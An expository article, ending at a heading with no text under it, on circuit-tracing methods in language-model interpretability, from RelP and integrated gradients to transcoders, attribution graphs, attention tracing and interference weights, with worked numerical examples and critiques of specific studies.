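Ablating neurons one at a time is impractical when nobody knows which ones matter. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and researchers count each one separately at every token, because it can do different things at different points in a text. The prompt "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens long, including a start token, so there are about 2.75 million candidates to ablate, each requiring its own run of the model.

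Circuit tracing estimates all these effects together. Researchers choose a number that summarises the model's answer and estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. They then do the same for the connections between the highest-scoring neurons and discard the rest. They use ablation only at the end, to test whether the remaining neurons and connections can perform the task.

### Scoring every neuron at once

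The model should continue the prompt above with "have" rather than "has", so a natural measure is m, the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". To isolate what makes the verb plural, researchers often pair the prompt with one that differs only in that respect, such as "The secretary near the cars". Suppose a neuron's activation is v on the first prompt and v′ on the second. Running the model on the first prompt with the neuron set to v′ shows exactly how much the difference between v and v′ affects m. This method, called activation patching, takes one run per neuron.

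Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes when v changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons. If there is no suitable second prompt, researchers set v′ to zero, and the score becomes activation × gradient.

A gradient describes small changes, though, and removing a neuron is often a large one. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1), one neuron contributed all of the 3, and m is the first number after normalisation. The root mean square is about 2.24, so m = 3 / 2.24 = 1.34. Removing the neuron would reduce m to 0, so its true effect is 1.34. But slightly increasing the first number also increases the divisor, so the gradient is only 0.045. The score is 3 × 0.045 = 0.13, a tenth of the true effect.

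Integrated gradients (IG) reduces this error by taking the gradient at several points between v′ and v:

score = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v at n evenly spaced points

In the example, the gradient falls from 1.24 when the neuron's contribution is 0.3 to 0.045 when it is 3. Its average over ten points is 0.379, which gives a score of 1.14. More points would bring the score closer to 1.34. For a single neuron, the score approaches the exact effect as points are added, because adding up a gradient along a path gives the total change. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version, which varies a unit's activation instead of the model's input. It needs a backward pass for every point, and ten points may be too few.

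### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the gradient instead of averaging it. The name stands for relevance patching:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v in a locally linearised model

The linearised model produces the same output as the real one on the prompt in question, but its gradients treat some quantities as constants:

| Operation | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
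| Normalisation | the divisor |
| Swish(z) = z × σ(z) | σ(z), which lies between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | how strongly each head attends to each token |

With the divisor fixed at 2.24, the gradient in the example is 1 / 2.24 = 0.447 and the score is 3 × 0.447 = 1.34. RelP computes the correct value in one backward pass.

RelP is exact here only because the neuron supplied all of the first number. If the neuron had supplied 2 and other units 1, removing it would leave a stream of (1, 1) and m would be 1. The neuron's true effect would be 0.34, but RelP would give 2 × 0.447 = 0.89. RelP measures the neuron's share of the current output and ignores that normalisation would enlarge whatever remained. Similarly, it does not count a neuron's influence on where an attention head attends.

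RelP needs one more rule for gated neurons, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the stream. If g · x = 2 and u · x = 3, σ(2) is 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 each, or 10.56 in total, which is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient through each such product. Otherwise, attribution would double each time a path went through a gated neuron.

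Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. The researchers added up the scores within each component before comparing them, so this experiment didn't test whether RelP ranks individual neurons correctly.

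Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, also tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Its average error score was 0.08, the same as that of the best method based on ordinary gradients, where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.74. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the task and the kind of unit, and the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on neurons.

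### Direct and total effects

RelP scores a connection in the same way, with the later neuron's activation in place of m. If s is the earlier neuron and t the later one,

edge = v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s

flow = (edge / v_t) × score of t

The edge is the part of t's activation that comes from s. The flow converts this into a share of the output, so edges into different neurons can be compared.

An earlier neuron can affect a later one directly or through neurons in between. Suppose an early neuron has an activation of 2, and its virtual weights are 1.5 to a late neuron and 1 to a middle neuron. The middle neuron's virtual weight to the late neuron is −1. If everything is linear, the early neuron's direct effect on the late neuron is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Its effect through the middle neuron is 2 × 1 × −1 = −2, so its total effect is 3 − 2 = 1. If the late neuron has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, the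 direct flow is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 and the total flow is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5.

A graph that also contains the middle neuron should use direct effects. Suppose the middle neuron gets all its activation from the early one. The direct edges into the late neuron are 3 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 1. With total effects, the edges would be 1 and −2, and the graph would count the −2 twice. One way to get the direct effect is to calculate the total effect and subtract every indirect path. Arora and colleagues instead stop the gradient from passing through the MLP blocks in between. Attention heads still carry effects from one token to another, at their fixed strengths.

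### Testing what remains

After scoring, researchers keep the neurons with the highest scores. To test the resulting circuit, they return to the real model, replace every other neuron's activation with its average, and calculate

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with all neurons averaged) / (m in the full model − m with all neurons averaged)

Suppose m is 5 in the full model, 1 when every neuron's activation is replaced with its average, and 4.8 when only neurons outside the circuit are replaced this way. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the activations of the circuit's neurons and leaves the others alone. If m is then 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Attention heads keep running throughout, so a circuit of neurons can get perfect scores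 without explaining what the heads do.

### Why neurons had looked worse

Marks and colleagues used this test to compare SAE features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few SAE nodes destroyed the model's ability to do the task, but doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds. Crowdworkers also found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

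But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector in the model, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their neurons were coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, none of which has a privileged basis, at least in theory.

Where we measure an MLP block matters because the output matrix spreads each hidden unit's effect over many coordinates. Suppose a block has one active hidden unit, with an activation of 2 and the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The block's contribution is a single number before the output matrix but becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) after it, where reproducing it takes all four coordinates. In a real model, one hidden unit writes to thousands of coordinates.

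Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison with RelP, keeping the same coordinates. Neuron circuits became somewhat more faithful, but the gap remained about as large, so a better attribution method was not enough by itself to close it.

| Study | Model | Neurons measured | SAE nodes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, with IG | Pythia-70M | coordinates of component outputs and the stream | under 100 for most of the performance | about 1,500 for half |
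| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with RelP | Pythia-70M | the same | about 100 for most of the performance | about 1,500 for half |
| Arora and colleagues, with RelP | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP hidden units | similar to neurons | about 200 for a near-perfect score |

### The comparison in Llama

Arora and colleagues changed both the place of measurement and the attribution method. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues:

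| Task | Example | Correct and incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The parents | are, is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like, likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have, has |

For each task, they scored units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection and covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each SAE had eight times as many entries as the activations had dimensions.

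With IG, circuits of MLP hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Scores for hidden units varied more and had more extreme values, so a few high-scoring units could account for more of the effect. These units were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons with IG, but switching to RelP removed it. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved circuits of MLP-output SAE features and did not improve circuits of residual-stream SAE features. Changing the place of measurement made a larger difference than changing the attribution method.

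This result is more impressive because the way researchers count nodes favors SAEs. An SAE doesn't reconstruct its input perfectly, so SAE circuits can include error nodes, each of which contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the model and one token. An error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, the same as a neuron, which is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't comparable. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, their SAE circuits broke down. Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes in SAE circuits, and neurons still matched them.

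The findings also held when the researchers scored neurons without paired prompts and when they replaced activations with zero instead of the average. In Gemma 2, circuits of hidden units were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in the 2-billion-parameter model, and much smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model. In both models, they were close in size to SAE circuits. Increasing the number of SAE entries from about 16,000 to 65,000 in the smaller model had little effect.

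This is good evidence against the claim that neuron circuits are necessarily much larger than SAE circuits, but it doesn't show that neurons would do as well on other tasks. All the prompts in a task share a template, and the averages come from these prompts, so a model with every neuron set to its average still has the information that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what differs between the prompts, which is mainly whether one noun is singular or plural. Two hundred neurons is small compared with 2.75 million candidates, but it is a lot for a single yes-or-no distinction.

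The comparison also depends on the choice of SAEs. Arora and colleagues tested one public collection per model family and didn't test transcoders, which imitate what an MLP block computes and are arguably a closer rival. SAEs with less absorption might also give smaller circuits.

A circuit of neurons can be as small as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features without being as easy to read. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", using automatic descriptions of the neurons. The circuit's overall layout made sense. At the first noun and the preposition after it, neurons in the middle layers tended to represent whether the noun was plural. At the last noun, neurons in late layers represented the form of the upcoming verb. But the descriptions often missed these roles. The description of one middle-layer neuron was "words indicating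 qualities or categories", but in the texts that activated it most, it responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another neuron's negative activations had the description "direct references to objects or concepts", though they mostly occurred on plural subjects.

### How many connections the circuit needs

Arora and colleagues also looked for important connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Using direct effects worked better than using total effects or IG, and reached a faithfulness of over 80%. They report that this took about 100,000 edges, or 10% of the candidates, but these figures are inconsistent. A thousand neurons can have at most 499,500 connections, since each pair can connect in only one direction. The paper gives a maximum of 500,000, so 10% would be about 50,000 edges, and 100,000 would be 20%. The error may have come from counting each pair in both directions,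 which would give about a million candidates.

Either number of edges is far more than anyone could read. It amounts to 50 to 100 edges for each of the 1,000 neurons, and the resulting circuit is less faithful than the best sets of 200 neurons. So the circuit is sparse in neurons but not obviously in connections.

The experiment is also a weak test of individual edges. Arora and colleagues say they ablated neurons, not edges, and removed a neuron only once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Deleting an edge between two neurons that both stay in the circuit therefore does not change the circuit's score. The result shows that direct effects help to choose neurons, but not that each remaining edge has the effect its own score implies.

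Edges between learned features can be just as hard to interpret. David, writing on the forum LessWrong, applied Marks and colleagues' algorithm to GPT-2 small and looked at the most important feature for each of five prompts. That feature matched the model's top prediction in only two cases, and in both, its strongest upstream connections led mostly to features with no clear meaning. Five prompts in an old model are weak evidence, but evidently a feature can be easy to interpret even when the part of the circuit that produced it is not.

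### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital. Anthropic researchers had already traced these two steps in a Claude model using cross-layer transcoders, a kind of learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether the steps would also be visible in neurons.

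Arora and colleagues sought to explain the sum of the five highest logits. They kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum and excluded 12 by hand, which left 257. The neurons' shares add up to more than 100% because a signal that passes through several neurons counts at each one. The researchers picked 23 of the 257 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Six neurons represented capitals, six represented states, two represented Dallas and two represented Texas. Four others made the model more likely to name a capital, and three made it more likely to say "Austin".

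The labels describe the neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all except "state", this changed the model's top prediction in ways that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

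They also tested one of the "say a capital" neurons on 50 similar questions. For most of these questions, changing the neuron's activation was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. This is the strongest result of the case study because the neuron had the same effect on many prompts.

The match with the earlier study is less surprising because Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and already knew which steps to look for. Steering provides a separate check, but they also chose the multiplier for each group. The experiments show that the model contains neurons for these steps and that these neurons affect its answer, but not what the other 234 neurons do or whether the two-step route is the only one the model uses.

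### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tried to remove the hand-picking. ADAG is a program that traces a circuit, sorts its neurons into groups and describes each group in words. It gives every neuron two lists of numbers, which the researchers call its attribution profile:

input attribution of token i = embedding of token i · gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding

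output contribution to logit j = activation × gradient of logit j with respect to the activation

The first list shows which earlier tokens made the neuron active, and the second shows which possible answers it made more or less likely. Both can involve tokens far from the one where the neuron is active. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time. A label based on the few words around a strong activation can therefore miss both the cause of the activation and its effect.

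ADAG groups neurons whose lists are similar. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' inputs and that of their outputs, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions therefore end up in different groups. ADAG averages the result over prompts and passes it to a standard clustering algorithm. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

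One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On eight groups that people selected from the Dallas circuit, its descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for a human expert's. For outputs, ADAG scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison was slightly unequal because ADAG used the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

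On the full set of capital questions, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Before any silencing, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing a group that ADAG had named "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing another group, described as promoting the first token of a capital city, made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Silencing most of the other groups one at a time had little effect. So ADAG found the main steps without anyone selecting neurons by their descriptions, but the researchers already understood this circuit well.

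They also used ADAG on a less familiar case, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The original prompt produced harmful advice about 28% of the time. Silencing a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling a group of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Each figure comes from 50 answers, which is enough to make effects this large convincing.

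Some of the labels were misleading. Removing a group called "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate of harmful advice to zero, and removing one called "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, the opposite of what the labels suggest. Tracing had found neurons that affected the rate, but for these two groups, only removing them showed whether they raised or lowered it.

### Communities that recur across prompts

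ADAG starts with a task that someone has chosen. The researchers behind *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, from the company Goodfire and Imperial College London, instead looked for groups of neurons that work together on ordinary text. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron at the last token by

|activation × ∂ log p/∂activation|

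where p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This uses ordinary gradients rather than RelP. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

The scoring was checked against neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 known to be involved in ordinary sums and 14 of the 15 known to be involved in questions about weekdays.

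The researchers tested each community by ablating neurons and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They counted a community as explaining a prompt if ablating it gave a divergence of at least 0.7 and ablating only the other neurons in the same layers gave at most 0.2. They never ablated seventeen neurons that were among the five highest-scoring in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They also required the layers themselves to matter, since otherwise any community would pass the second test.

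The six neurons that help the model follow "an" with a vowel sound pass both tests easily. Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing everything else in their layers, except the four of those 17 neurons that are also there, gave 0.053.

No single neuron in the community is essential. With the other neurons in those layers removed, losing any one of the six, even the strongest, left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as keeping them all. Keeping only the strongest gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were absent. The predictions changed much only when two or three particular neurons were missing. The researchers call this redundant voting. Other communities are less robust. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

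In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared ways of choosing the neurons. Communities built from activation × gradient explained 9.9% of prompts. Those built from activation alone explained 2.7%, no better than the 2.9% for communities with their members shuffled. A neuron's effect on the output is therefore a much better guide than its activation to which other neurons it works with.

With the full ten million prompts, communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Even these explanations are partial, because the rest of the model remains intact. On some of the other prompts, about 90% of the total, the method may have missed small groups of neurons, because it assigns each neuron to only one community per clustering and leaves out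 the last two layers. Others may involve too many neurons to explain briefly. This could be more common in larger models if inneratom-ai's finding that they need more neurons per token also applies to circuits.

The communities also tend to do simple things. According to an automatic classification, 42.3% complete common phrases and 19.5% suppress a particular word. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of the prompts explained, because rules such as the one for "an" come up often. Retrieving facts and computing answers, the category closest to the Dallas example, makes up 3.7% of communities and 2.9% of the prompts explained. However, the method looks for neurons only at the last token, so it would miss any step the model carries out at an earlier token, such as working out at the word "Dallas" that the city is in Texas.

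## Describing learned features by their connections

Like a neuron, a learned feature has an input side and an output side. In a sparse autoencoder, the input side is the encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and the output side is the decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually identify a feature with its decoder vector alone, but Liu and Deng treat it as the pair, because one side can be recognisable when the other is not. The methods for describing neurons by their connections should therefore also work for features, though connecting one feature to another takes some extra steps.

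### Getting past the MLP block

An MLP block between two SAE features can carry an effect from one to the other, but the strength of this effect varies with the input. A feature's contribution to a neuron may make no difference on one text and turn the neuron on in another, depending on the neuron's other inputs. A typical SAE feature involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

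Patching and gradients can measure such a connection, but only on one input at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature on one text, but not whether Polish surnames always drive it or whether English surnames would too.

Their solution is to replace the MLP block with a transcoder:

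z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The equations are the same as for a standard SAE except for the target: x is the block's input, and the transcoder has to reproduce the block's output. The transcoder's features now do the work of the neurons, so an effect no longer has to pass through any neuron on its way from one feature to the next. Leaving out normalisation, the direct contribution of feature *i* to a later feature *j* at the same token is

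activation of *i* × (decoder vector of *i* · encoder vector of *j*)

Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight, which anyone can compute once the transcoders exist.

The same calculation connects features to tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of every token's embedding with the encoder vector of one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, so the feature's subject is clear without any example text.

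Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a Pythia model without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. Transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, although the researchers had chosen the learning rate for transcoders and used it for both.

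### One feature for several layers

If every layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often appears in several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. Their alternative is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the kind of dictionary used in Anthropic's original study of the Dallas question.

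A CLT feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all the features so far write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that take their input at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. Training minimises the total squared error across all layers, plus a penalty on active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes replacing the penalty with a fixed total of active features per token across all layers, so the number in each layer can vary.

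With a CLT, a few features in the first layer replace the chain of seven Copenhagen features. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to answer was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. The shorter paths make the graph easier to follow, but they may not be the ones the model uses. In the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other layer by layer. The CLT can't represent this back-and-forth, so its account is wrong if the original model works that way.

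CLTs also take a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers needs 528 sets of decoder vectors instead of 32. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with its largest CLT, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest predictions.

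Arora and colleagues did not compare neurons with transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues did. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and tried many thresholds. Ordinary transcoders did much better than the remaining neurons, both at preserving predictions and on automated scores for interpretability, and CLTs did better still. This is compatible with the result in Llama, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons that mattered for one grammatical distinction, while a threshold keeps whichever neurons are most active and has to preserve the whole prediction. The threshold also removes every negative activation, which puts neurons at a disadvantage if the models are gated.

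### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that matches the model half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model and record how strongly each attention head attends to each token, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the CLT's reconstruction error at every layer and token. They then rebuild the calculation with CLT features in place of neurons, hold attention and the divisors at their recorded values, and add the errors back.

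The result is a graph with four kinds of nodes: active features, token embeddings, errors and output logits. An edge from node s to node t has the strength

edge = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through the attention heads. Suppose s writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 0.5) at the next, t reads (2, 1) at a later layer, and no attention head is involved. Then w is (1.5, 0.5) · (2, 1) = 3.5, and if s has an activation of 0.4, the edge is 1.4. With attention and the divisors fixed, a feature's edges add up exactly to its pre-activation, apart from any bias. RelP gets the same simplicity for neurons by the same means.

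One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. These letter features then feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Reversing the sign of a word's features weakened the features downstream of them, as expected from the graph.

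Unpruned graphs are too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The standard pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is not obviously better than the 50,000 to 100,000 edges in Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit. The graphs become readable largely because people sort the features into groups by hand and pick out the parts that seem most interesting.

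The corrected calculation gives exactly the model's output, but only because the errors make up the difference, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the strength of influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one, which is high enough to make the graph a useful source of hypotheses. They also compared the effects of the same change in the graph's version of the calculation and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

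Their study of addition shows both the appeal and the limits of describing features by their connections. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features tracks the rough size of the sum and another tracks its last digit. In the second set, a feature that detects final digits of 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers reversed the features for a final 6 in the first number, Haiku answered 98, with the same tens digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

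Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software that lets outside researchers build these graphs for models with public weights. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Google DeepMind have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

### Why the model attended there

Holding attention fixed means that a graph can show what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to the first token. Sometimes that is the main thing to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer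 B to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. If the stream at each token is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

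score = sum over *i* and *j* of a_i × a_j × (d_i · M d_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here feature *i* is active at the current token and feature *j* at the earlier one, the a's are their activations, the d's are their decoder vectors, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. For the second "Aunt", the important pairs linked features on that token to features on "Sally" for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features only where the relevant heads compute their keys, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead.

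In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Moving those features to another option changed the answer. How the "correct answer" features arose remains unclear, because error nodes obscure most of their inputs.

Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of paths through attention heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. To keep track of which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but no edge runs through heads in different layers. However, this puts the MLP blocks back between the features, so the connections through them again depend on the prompt. Explaining an attention score also doesn't fully explain attention, since a head may attend to a token mainly because the other tokens have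 low scores.

Error nodes are the other large gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops at any error node. In one example, a user asks Haiku for password-stealing software, writing with random capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the request. This is a problem for safety research, where unusual inputs often matter most. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. For example, features for familiar names switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer, and a graph of active features can't show this.

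### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the virtual weights between transcoder features are fixed, so researchers can read them directly without using prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that had no clear relation to games.

Superposition makes such weights unavoidable. The two-dimensional layer in the earlier example represents Korean text by (0.8, 0.6), citations by (−0.6, 0.8) and HTTP requests by (0, −1). If a later layer has a feature for each property and reads along the same directions, the earlier Korean feature has a virtual weight of 1 to the later Korean feature, which is useful, and 0 to the citation feature. But its weight to the HTTP feature is −0.6, because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. If Korean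 text and HTTP requests never occur together, this weight has no effect, because the HTTP feature would be off anyway when the Korean feature is active.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) produced interference weights in tiny networks where they knew the correct answer. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were similar in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. In their more realistic networks, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

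Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter model trained on real text. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse. It also involves no learned features, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

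The weight does little harm because other parts of the model outvote it. To measure this, Turner and colleagues defined a weight's effectiveness as

½ × average over inputs of Var_p(a)

where a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those numbers, weighted by the model's probability for each token. Suppose a weight adds 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001. On that input its effectiveness is ½ × 16 × 0.0001, or about 0.0008. A weight that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, about 130 times as much. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

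This is encouraging for single features, but nobody could read the whole model this way. The tiny model has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and logits. Removing the least effective 70% raised its loss by only about 0.01, but left roughly 100 million. Turner and colleagues also ablated a random sample of weights individually, and almost half of them helped the model on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

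Better ways of finding interference may still help. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep instead of scoring each one by a formula. On Olah and colleagues' toy network, it separated useful weights from interference more cleanly than the alternatives. But Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method would do much better in their model, because so many of its weights are useful.

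### Weighting connections by co-activation

Effectiveness is costly to compute in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues use a simpler measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. If V_ij is the virtual weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, and a_i and a_j are their activations, then

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to the activation of the target. TWERA therefore estimates how much the source contributes when the target is active.

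Suppose the source has activations of 4, 0, 2 and 0 on four tokens. One target has a virtual weight of 3 from it and activations of 0, 3, 0 and 0. The two are never active together, so TWERA is zero despite the large weight. A second target has a virtual weight of 0.5 and activations of 1, 0, 3 and 0. The average product of the source's and target's activations is (4 + 6) / 4 = 2.5, and the target's average activation is 1, so TWERA is 0.5 × 2.5 / 1 = 1.25. The connections of the feature for names of games made much more sense when ranked by TWERA. Those that already looked reasonable, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

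The improvement comes partly from no longer relying on weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with tiny virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together and could change with the sample of text. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their connection scores close to zero even if it is important.

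Another way to reduce interference is to consider only features that are active on a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition and found that most of the virtual weights between such features made sense without reweighting.

### Two features for green

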